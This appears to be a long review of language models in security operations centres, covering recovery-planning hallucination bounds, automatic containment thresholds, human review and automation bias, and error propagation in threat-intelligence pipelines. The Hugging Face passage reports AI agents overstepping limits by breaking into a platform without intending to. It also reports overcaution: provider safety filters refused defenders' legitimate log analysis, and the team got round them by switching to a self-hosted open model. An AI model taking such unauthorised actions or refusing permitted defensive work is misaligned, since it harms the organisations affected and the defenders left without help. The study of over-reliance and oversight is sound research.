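| Fine-tuned small model, full method | 13.46 | 8.40% | 3.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 11.12% | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 11.99% | 4.48% |
| o3 | 17.28 | 12.26% | 4.21% |
| Full method without threat intelligence | 14.68 | 9.58% | 4.13% |
| Full method without planning | 20.87 | 15.91% | 7.75% |
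| Full method without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 20.48% | 12.64% |

The small model needed 17% fewer actions than Gemini 2.5 and 22% fewer than o3. Its failure rate was about the same as Gemini's, given the spread between runs. The large models answered without the fine-tuning, lookups and simulations, and all three date from 2025. The test therefore doesn't show that a small model would beat a current large one given the same help.

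Threat intelligence made the least difference of the three components, saving a little over one action. That may be because the incidents came from datasets published between 2014 and 2024, and the data used to train a model in 2025 probably covers attacks that old. Looking up threat intelligence would probably help more with a newly discovered flaw.

### What the bound on hallucination assumes

Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on how often their method picks a "hallucinated" action, which they define as one that has no effect on the expected time to recovery. The proof has two parts. The first concerns cases in which at least one of the proposed actions is useful. The method is then certain to pick a useful one if

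δ > 2 × η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that any useful action saves. J is the longest expected recovery from any state, J′ is the model's estimate of J, and η measures how far the model's predictions differ from what happens, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong).

If J and J′ are both 10 steps and a useful action saves at least one step, the inequality becomes 1 > 220 × η, so η must be below 0.0045. The model would have to predict the results of every possible action almost perfectly to meet this condition. The guarantee does not apply when the condition fails, but the experiments suggest that the method still helps.

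The second part covers the chance that all the proposed actions are useless. If the model produces a useless action with probability h, then N independent proposals are all useless with probability h to the power N. Since nobody knows h, Hammar and colleagues estimate it from a sample and add a safety margin. With 30 sampled actions and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.28. If three of the 30 were useless, h could be as high as 0.38:

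three proposals: 0.38³ ≈ 0.05

ten proposals: 0.38¹⁰ < 0.0001

Asking for more proposals may reduce the risk less than this calculation implies, because they all come from the same model reading the same logs. Suppose the model understands 90% of incidents perfectly and completely misreads the other 10%. Its overall rate of useless actions is 0.10, but every proposal in a misread incident is useless, so the risk stays at 10% however many proposals the SOC requests, whereas the formula has it approach zero. In the experiment, the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of proposals grew, much more slowly than the formula predicts. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of simulations, and related errors could also slow the decline.

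Their definition also leaves out harm. An action that slows the recovery, such as wiping the wrong server, has an effect and so is not "hallucinated", and the proof assumes that every action that isn't hallucinated helps. Recovery time also doesn't account for disruption, so a plan that shuts down the whole hospital could score well if it needed few steps. Hammar and colleagues advise that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out.

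### Language models in real responses

First-hand accounts of real incidents describe models being used mainly for investigation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its Claude models. Over about ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its threat intelligence team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation, but Anthropic did not publish how often Claude was wrong or how much time it saved.

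Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how autonomous agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform in July 2026. A language model that sorts the company's security data helped raise the alarm when several signals turned out to be connected. The company's analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded actions to rebuild the timeline, extract IoCs, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

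The investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but a SOC that relies on one outside provider could well have the same problem.

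According to the disclosure, the company contained the incident by closing the hole, rebuilding the affected machines, and revoking and replacing credentials. The company credits AI with the detection and analysis, but doesn't describe a model making any of these changes. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, so it provides stronger evidence of the AI's speed than of its accuracy.

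Hugging Face did all this before it knew who the attacker was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had not intended the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

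### The argument for automatic containment

If agents can investigate in minutes, it is tempting to let them act as well. The argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers move faster than people can respond.
2. The containing action is reversible.
3. The model is accurate enough.
4. Delay costs more than a false alarm.
5. So the software should act without waiting for a person.

Practitioners disagree about the conclusion, and the premises hold up better for the receptionist's account than for the appointment server.

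Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can encrypt a server or spread to others within minutes. An intruder with a working password can copy files just as quickly, and waiting for the receptionist to answer the phone at 02:14 may mean waiting until morning. The Hugging Face attackers also moved fast. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, and quotes Hugging Face on "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into the company's main systems to Saturday 11 July and the end of their access to Monday 13 July. Waking someone up could have avoided much of that delay, and is much less risky than letting software disconnect servers. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

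An intruder who has been reading files on an appointment server for three weeks may do little further damage in the next 20 minutes. The case for acting immediately is strong if the logs show files being encrypted, but weaker if they show only an old connection.

**Reversibility.** An administrator can unlock an account in a minute, and most locked-out receptionists would lose little more than time. But if a doctor can't open a patient's medication list during an emergency, the patient may suffer harm that unlocking the account won't undo. Reconnecting a server is also quick in principle, but staff will first want to know that it is clean, and by then the clinics may have sent patients home. Switching the server off instead of disconnecting it would also erase the evidence in its memory.

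Attackers may try to exploit automatic containment. If 20 failed logins lock an account, anyone who knows the staff's user names can lock out a whole hospital ward. An attacker might also shut down the appointment system without breaking into it, by planting log entries that get its server disconnected.

None of the tests above measured how often an agent would lock the wrong account or disconnect a healthy server. *ExCyTIn-Bench* comes closest, but it starts from a real attack and accepts an answer that names a wrong account as long as it also names the right one.

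Vendors claim much better results for complete products. TechIntelPro repeats a claim by Simbian, which sells AI agents to SOCs, that its product reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks. Simbian also tested 11 models without its software, and none passed its benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the evidence for each ATT&CK tactic, and every model missed whole categories of attack. Good software around a model can help a great deal, but Simbian sells such software and benefits from both results. The 95% figure also means little without a definition of accuracy, because accuracy is misleading when most alerts are harmless.

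Locking the receptionist's account by mistake does far less harm than leaving an intruder in it, but disconnecting the server by mistake might do nearly as much harm as the attack. The fourth premise therefore depends on how likely the attack is and how the two harms compare.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and D the cost of not acting on a real attack. The expected costs are:

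acting: (1 − p) × F

not acting: p × D

Acting is cheaper when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a simple rule:

act if p > F / (F + D)

Suppose the hospital measures harm in hours of lost work. Locking the account by mistake loses 1 hour and leaving an intruder in it loses 50, so the threshold for locking it is 1/51, or about 2%. Disconnecting the server by mistake loses 40 hours and failing to disconnect it during a real attack also loses 50, so the threshold for disconnecting it is 40/90, or about 44%. If the probability of an attack is 20%, the software should lock the account and leave the server connected.

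D should include only the damage that the action would prevent. If the intruder has already copied the patient files, locking the account might save 10 hours of work instead of 50, which raises the threshold to 1/11, or 9%. The same change raises the threshold for the server to 40/50, or 80%. A smaller step can be better than either extreme. If blocking only the server's connections to outside addresses still saved 50 hours of work, and wasted 5 hours in a false alarm, the threshold would be 5/55, or 9%.

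A 2% threshold also produces many false alarms. If 100 accounts each had a 2% chance of being compromised, the rule would be close to locking all of them, even though about 98 would not be compromised. Locking one account may lose someone an hour of work, but locking 98 in a night could leave a ward with nobody who can open a patient's record. Because the harm can grow faster than the number of locked accounts, a hospital should limit how many the software can lock before a person has to approve more.

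The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a model gives the server a 60% chance of being under attack, but only 30% of the cases it rates this way are real. The rule recommends disconnecting it, because 60% is above 44%. The true expected costs are:

disconnecting: 0.70 × 40 = 28 hours

leaving it connected: 0.30 × 50 = 15 hours

The hospital loses an average of 13 hours each time the model is overconfident in this way. The same error would not matter for the account, because 30% is still far above the 2% threshold for locking it, but errors at the low end would. If the model rates a case at 1% when the true figure is 5%, the software leaves the account open, with an expected loss of 2.5 hours. Locking it would have reduced the expected loss to less than one hour.

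Models' stated confidence was badly wrong in the extraction tests, so a SOC shouldn't put it straight into this formula. It could instead record past cases, count how many at each level of confidence turned out to be real attacks, and use those shares. For the server, a few dozen cases might be enough to show that a stated 60% really means about 30%. This is harder for the account, where the SOC might need to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 1%. Those rates would produce about two real attacks and one real attack in 100 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The SOC would need roughly a thousand investigated cases to tell the rates apart, and the attackers may well have changed their methods by then.

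## Human review and reliance on model output

Most developers of these systems want a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. This review is effective only if the person has the time, evidence and knowledge to reject the output. If a hospital, for example, merely requires someone to approve the output, the review is nominal and does not protect the hospital.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, quote a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night do look like an intruder copying files, and every log entry behind the verdict was probably accurate. An analyst who knows the backup schedule can reject the verdict in seconds, but a newcomer who sees the same logs without knowing the schedule has no grounds to disagree, so the newcomer's approval adds nothing. The opposite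 mistake would be worse, because if analysts get used to dismissing night-time transfers, an intruder who copies patient files at backup time may go unnoticed.

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies, and so checking it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by disconnecting a backup server, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the underlying tendency "automation bias" and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

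### Interviews with 25 practitioners

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from the SOCs of 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers, heads of security and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All had used language models. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The researchers sorted the answers into 15 uses in six groups.

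| Group | Examples | Participants' views |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and detection rules | A quick start, but the models know too little about particular products and networks |
| Incident detection | Spotting anomalies and phishing | Doubtful about anomalies, more hopeful about phishing |
| Incident analysis | Triage, malware analysis, searching for hidden intruders | Help is welcome, but people should decide |
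| Incident response | Planning, containment, incident reports | Reports are a good use; containment is disputed |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | Useful, but only a modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat intelligence, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Almost all found the summaries helpful |

A majority of participants refused to delegate core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. Participants rated reporting and summarising highly for both impact and feasibility. One engineer, whose SOC was still testing automatic report writing when interviewed, later told the researchers that it was in daily use.

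Summaries need effective review too, because a hospital director deciding whether to notify patients may see nothing else. In a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model took less effort and were easier to read.

In earlier research, SOC staff complained mostly about false alarms. Thurner and colleagues found that the worry had shifted to attacks that a model dismisses and nobody rechecks. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, and a few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility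 when a machine is involved in the decision. According to the manager with the backup problem, the model keeps being right, so people skip one review, then another, until it is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over.

Some participants also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others said that models help junior staff most. If both are right, the junior staff who benefit most from a model can't reliably spot its mistakes.

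A majority of participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for a single alert, but false alarms use up reviewers' time and patience, so too many could lead to the missed attacks that participants feared.

### The dispute over locking accounts

Participants disagreed about whether a model should be able to lock a suspicious account by itself. One analyst thought waiting for a person was more dangerous than a wrong decision: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator could unlock it the next day. Another analyst thought automated actions were too risky and doubted they were feasible.

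The heads of security mostly argued that they had no choice but to automate because there were too many alerts for people to handle. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application for "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

The first analyst has the better argument about ordinary office accounts, where the containment threshold is very low. The second has a point about accounts that patient care or other systems depend on, such as the one that runs the nightly backups.

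### What interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to learn how people reason and to discover uses and worries the researcher had not thought of. They can also expose gaps between advice and practice. For example, almost all participants brought up retrieval, mainly as a way to reduce invented content, but only one reported using it.

The participants' self-reports can't show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict. People may overstate how carefully they check, or hide unauthorised use. The participants volunteered for a study of language models and came mostly from Western Europe. Thurner and colleagues asked them to rate five named risks, including over-reliance, so its high rating doesn't mean that everyone would have raised it unprompted. The study's tables mark a use or problem as based on experience if even one participant had met it in practice, which makes some look better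 established than they are.

The 25 interviews also cannot show how many organisations use these tools. The security company Flashpoint collected recent figures for its *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Report: 2026*, which *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026) covered in October. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports from the same survey that almost half were using or piloting agents in threat intelligence. These figures can both be right if about as many teams were piloting the technology as had deployed it. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

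### What analysts asked GPT-4

Records of what analysts do avoid some of the problems with interviews. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as correcting an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

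Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context, and prefer to make the decision themselves. This agrees with what Thurner's participants said, but the study's setup may partly explain the result. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it had little basis for a verdict. Analysts with a current agent that can search the logs might well ask for verdicts more often.

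A model's explanation can also determine an analyst's decision even when the analyst hasn't asked for a verdict. If GPT-4 describes a malicious command as a routine software update, the analyst may close the alert and still feel that they made the decision themselves. Singh and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's answers were correct, but they noticed that one analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent errors. This suggests that analysts caught at least some mistakes.

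The researchers also didn't measure speed or workload. But *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of language models in security, cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts as finding that the models reduced workload. The study it cites is evidently this one.

### Faster work, and whether it is right

Microsoft's Security Copilot is a language-model assistant that summarises incidents, explains scripts and writes log queries. In a Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. There was no clear difference in the first two months after adoption, but from the third month the adopters resolved incidents 30.13% faster relative to the other group. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard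 error that implies a 95% range from almost nothing to about 51%.

All three researchers worked at Microsoft, and they acknowledge they can't show that Copilot caused the improvement. For example, a SOC with a bigger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month. The researchers also counted only incidents resolved within 12 hours. They did not measure whether analysts resolved them correctly, and an analyst who accepts wrong verdicts without checking would also close incidents faster.

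Randomised experiments can rule out explanations such as a bigger budget, and some have measured accuracy as well. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which outside participants did four tasks, and reports that Copilot improved both speed and accuracy. *From Hype to ROI* cites a trial, probably the same one, in which analysts worked 22% to 26% faster overall, but experts were about 26% slower on an incident-response task.

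*From Hype to ROI* also points out that the published time savings don't isolate the effort of correcting wrong output. Suppose a model cuts a 60-minute task to 45 minutes, but one result in five is wrong and the analyst has to start again without it:

45 + 0.20 × 60 = 57 minutes

The saving falls from 15 minutes to three, and that assumes the analyst notices every wrong result.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent from Dropzone AI on simulated incidents. Analysts who used it were 45% to 61% faster and, according to the Alliance, 22% to 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) adds that the test randomly assigned 148 people to work with or without the agent, but it gives smaller gains in accuracy: 97% with the agent against 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% against 81% in the other.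 It also treats the two groups' similar confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, as a sign that the agent did not cause over-reliance. This is weak evidence, because over-reliance leads to mistakes only when the agent is wrong, so an experiment has to include wrong answers to detect it.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, did include them. This was another Microsoft test of a Microsoft product, an agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. The 167 participants were professional security analysts, and each sorted 25 real emails into malicious and harmless. Of these analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and 52 worked without the agent. The remaining 59 received the emails in an order set by the agent, with the suspicious ones first, but did not know an agent was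 involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Each false verdict came with a plausible explanation taken from a similar email. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

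| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | With the verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Called the email harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correct | Called the email malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrong | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of over-reliance in security work. Its percentages correspond to about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict and nine of the 52 who worked alone. The false alarms had much less effect, and their six-point difference could be due to chance. Analysts therefore deferred to the agent mainly when it reported no threat, which is the mistake Thurner's participants feared.

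The agent was still useful overall. Analysts who saw its correct verdicts raised far fewer false alarms and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono also calculated the effect of letting the agent close every email it judged harmless, so that analysts saw only the rest. With a perfect agent, F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.93. With an agent whose precision and recall were both 0.80, F1 would be 0.77, but recall would be 0.70, compared with 0.79 for analysts working alone. That fall in recall was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience.

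Bono recommends this arrangement because analysts usually agree with a "harmless" verdict, so reviewing those emails adds little. That is true of the review in the experiment, where analysts saw the verdict before judging the email, but analysts who never saw it caught 83% of the same malicious emails. A SOC could drop the review, as Bono suggests, or change it to catch more malicious emails.

Practice at a specific task may matter more than general experience. Analysts with a year or less of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because junior staff handle most phishing reports.

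### How many errors get through

The value of a review depends on its catch rate, the share of the model's errors that reviewers notice and correct:

errors remaining = verdicts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 verdicts a day, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors:

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.50) = 10

A team of reviewers with 2,000 minutes a day between them can spend two minutes on each of 1,000 verdicts, which is roughly what Bono's participants seem to have needed per email. The table uses assumed catch rates to show what could happen if the number of verdicts rises but the team stays the same size.

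| Verdicts a day | Time for each | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 minute | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 24 seconds | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 12 seconds | 10% | 20 | 180 |

With ten times as many verdicts, 18 times as many errors get past review, even though the model is as accurate as before and a person still approves every verdict. To get back to ten missed errors a day at the highest volume, the hospital would need a model with an error rate of about 0.11% instead of 2%.

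Nobody has measured how steeply the catch rate falls in a SOC, but there are good reasons to expect it to fall. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. Twelve seconds is also too short to open a log, let alone find out when the backups run.

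A SOC can estimate its own catch rate by planting known errors among the verdicts, as Bono did. The estimate will be rough at first. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The SOC also has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

### Evidence for each claim

Reviewers can catch more of a model's errors when checking is quicker. The model can attach a log entry or report to each claim, much as the Threat Research Agent links its additions to sources for the experts who correct its drafts. Singh and colleagues go further and suggest that when analysts want to know whether something is malicious, the model should show the evidence without a verdict.

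According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line in a sign-in log meets that condition, while three paragraphs of fluent reasoning may not. One of Thurner's participants warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

Links are also little help when the model has left something out. In the backup case, they would lead to real records of large encrypted transfers but not to the backup schedule, the one document that mattered. A reviewer needs a way to search for other explanations, and the model could help by listing what it did not check.

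### Sampling dismissed alerts

Reviewers tend to look at the alerts the model flags, so they may catch none of the alerts it wrongly dismisses. A SOC can correct this by having analysts investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts.

Suppose a model dismisses 900 alerts a day, and nine of them are real attacks. An analyst who investigates a random 90 of the 900 will find about one of the nine on an average day, and on some days none. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual attacks, but a better way to estimate how often the model misses them. If analysts investigate 300 randomly chosen dismissals and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissals are wrong. At 900 dismissals a day, that could still mean up to nine missed attacks daily.

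The estimate also assumes that analysts recognise an attack when they see one. Analysts who know that the model dismissed an alert may be inclined to agree, as nearly half of Bono's analysts were. The SOC should mix the sampled alerts with ordinary ones and hide the model's verdicts.

### A second opinion before the model's answer

The strictest design has analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's. Bono's figures give an idea of the possible trade-off. Suppose the hospital's agent dismisses 1,000 emails, of which 50 are malicious. Analysts who see its verdicts would catch about 27 of the 50 and flag 133 harmless emails. Analysts who judge the emails without the agent would catch about 41, or 14 more, but would flag more than 330 harmless emails, or some 200 more.

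Letting analysts see the verdict afterwards might remove many of those false alarms, but it could also lead them to abandon correct answers. Bono did not test this. In an experiment outside security, reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI's analysis and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but some said they deferred to the analysis because they saw the AI as an expert, which suggests that answering first doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. Singh and colleagues also note that people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice.

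Having analysts reach their own judgement before they see the model's output saves no time, because they have to do the whole task first. A hospital could reasonably skip this step for reported spam but require it before anyone disconnects the appointment server.

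## How an error in one stage reaches later stages

Error propagation occurs when a later stage treats an earlier stage's mistake as fact. For example, a model may take a hash from the wrong sentence, and that hash may then become a detection rule, an entry in a shared database and a line in a briefing. Reviewers often see only the end of this process.

If a model lists the genuine PDF reader's hash from the HeronLoader report as malicious, the next model can write a valid rule for that hash and still cause harm. A better rule-writing model wouldn't help unless it could also see the report.

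*From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) describes a security compliance system with the same weakness. GPT-4.1 reads a site's documents and lists its assets, and an ordinary database lookup then fetches each asset's known vulnerabilities (CVEs). If GPT-4.1 lists a generic "Windows" when the documents mention only Windows 7 and Windows Server 2012, the lookup returns real CVEs for a product the site doesn't have. In a test, the system found about 398 CVEs for eight assets, or roughly 50 each, so one wrong asset could add dozens of irrelevant CVEs to a patching list. Staff who notice them, though, know to check the asset list GPT-4.1 produced.

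### Propagation and common causes

Two stages can also both make mistakes because they use the same wrong source, without either causing the other's mistake. Suppose a vendor wrongly reports that the HeronLoader attackers got in by phishing. Two models read the report. One lists the phishing technique, and the other recommends resetting everyone's email password. Correcting the list of techniques would not change the recommendation, because the second model never used the list.

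A SOC can check whether an error in the second stage came from the first by correcting the first stage's output by hand and running the second stage again. If the second stage's answer is now right, the error had propagated. If it is still wrong, something else is causing the error, perhaps the source that both stages read.

An error in information that all the agents share can do more damage than an error in one agent's input. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) compares the two on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. Accuracy was lower when the error was in the shared task description, for every combination of workflow, model and type of error. An agent that gets a false statement from another agent may still have the true version from somewhere else.

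### A simple model of a chain

Let p(k) be the probability that the output of stage k is correct. Let a be the chance that a stage gives a correct output from a correct input, and b the chance that it gives a correct output from a wrong one. Then:

p(k) = a × p(k−1) + b × (1 − p(k−1))

Take a chain of four stages in which the first is right 90% of the time and a is also 0.9. The probability of a correct output after each stage is:

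no recovery (b = 0): 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66

some recovery (b = 0.3): 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.78

Every stage looks good on its own, but without recovery a third of the final outputs are wrong. Halving the error rate of the three later stages, so that a is 0.95, would raise the final accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77. Leaving them as they are and letting them recover from three wrong inputs in ten raises it to 0.78. Recovery therefore matters about as much here as the accuracy that benchmarks usually measure, and it matters more as the chain gets longer. After ten stages, accuracy falls to 0.35 without recovery, while with b at 0.3 it levels off at:

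b / (1 − a + b) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

Whether a stage can correct an earlier error depends largely on the information it receives. An attribution model that receives only a list of techniques cannot detect that one of them was never in the report. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes a chain of this kind, in which one model call diagnoses an incident, a second plans repairs from the diagnosis and a third assesses the plan's risks. If the first call wrongly identifies a new software version as the cause, the second may plan to remove that version, and the third will assess the risks of removing it.

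The formula is a simplification. Real stages differ in accuracy, and a report can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Later stages can also make an error worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks whether they correct, preserve, weaken or worsen it. A bigger problem is that errors at different stages can share a cause. If a planted report misleads every stage, b may be close to zero for that incident even if it averages 0.3 over the year.

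### Experiments with planted errors

Several teams have measured how well later stages recover from an early error, mostly by inserting one and tracking its effects. They worked with arithmetic, exam questions and company accounts, so their results are better evidence of how errors spread than of how often they would spread in CTI.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split maths problems into four stages and planted a wrong result in the first, so every correct final answer was a recovery from that error. When each stage received only the previous stage's output, Phi-4, a small open model, got 19% of the answers right. When the later stages also received the original problem, it got 58% right. Without a planted error, Phi-4 scored about 83% whether or not the later stages received the problem.

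After a planted error, seeing the problem raised the accuracy of three other small models by 23 to 39 percentage points. Two of them gained nearly as much when there was no error, so some of the improvement had little to do with errors. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed the benefit, so longer prompts don't explain it. Phi-4's accuracy rose by another 21 points when an uninformative line replaced the faulty message, so a wrong message was worse for it than none. A CTI system might likewise do better to send "attacker unknown" to the next stage than a weak guess.

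Whether a model recovers from an error also depends on the kind of error. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of calculations. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always recovered. It recovered from ambiguous instructions 30% of the time, but never from a false value in its context, and retrying repeated the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 never recovered from false values either. The test's design partly explains these failures, because each step needed the number from the step before and there was no second source for it. A SOC often has a second source, such as its own logs.

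Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked errors that models made on their own, rather than planted ones, in a chain of planner, executor and critic. Later stages corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 0.25% to 1.9%. Barrak seems to have calculated the correction rates as a share of all questions, including those the previous stage had answered correctly, so the share of wrong answers that were corrected was probably higher.

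### How a wrong figure turns into prose

Errors also become harder to recognise as they pass through later stages. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong figures into the output of the first stage of a system that writes financial reports. In their example, a false cost of $71.2 billion for Boeing becomes a growth rate of 8.3%, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and finally part of a report that a reviewing model approves. GPT-4o detected 72% of the wrong figures in the first stage's output but only 51% in the final text. In CTI, a wrong hash could similarly lead to a sentence about a "sophisticated campaign" that no longer contains the hash.

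Singh and Pawar then compared three designs. Without checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks after every stage. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a team checks at all, but the comparison was uneven because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also passed corrections on to the next stage. In practice, an analyst who finds an error in a finished report can send it back for correction.

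The checks also compared figures with reference values, which a SOC studying a new attack doesn't have. Together, the three checks missed 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the 10.6% that Singh and Pawar predict by multiplying the individual miss rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The combined rate was higher because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. A second check catches more new errors if it uses different evidence from the first.

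### Failures across the four stages

Meng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on where models fail in CTI itself. In a 2025 study, later revised, they tested 15 models on 28 tasks across their four stages: contextualisation, attribution, prediction and mitigation. Eight were general models: GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok-2, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The other seven, including Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat, had extra security training. They used about 54,000 test cases, with some overlap between tasks, from four benchmarks and public sources such as the National Vulnerability Database.

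The table shows some of the scores. AUC is the chance that a model scores a true case higher than a false one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Stage | Task and measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Best security-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualisation | Link an observation to the right CVE (accuracy) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Contextualisation | Judge a source's reliability (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
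| Attribution | Choose the actor from a list (accuracy) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Attribution | Spot a false flag (F1) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Prediction | Predict whether attackers will exploit a flaw (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mitigation | Decide which patches apply (F1) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Newer models may well do better, but some of these scores already overstate the models' ability. GPT-5 identified the right threat actor 89% of the time when choosing from a list, but only 39% of the time in AthenaBench, where it had no list.

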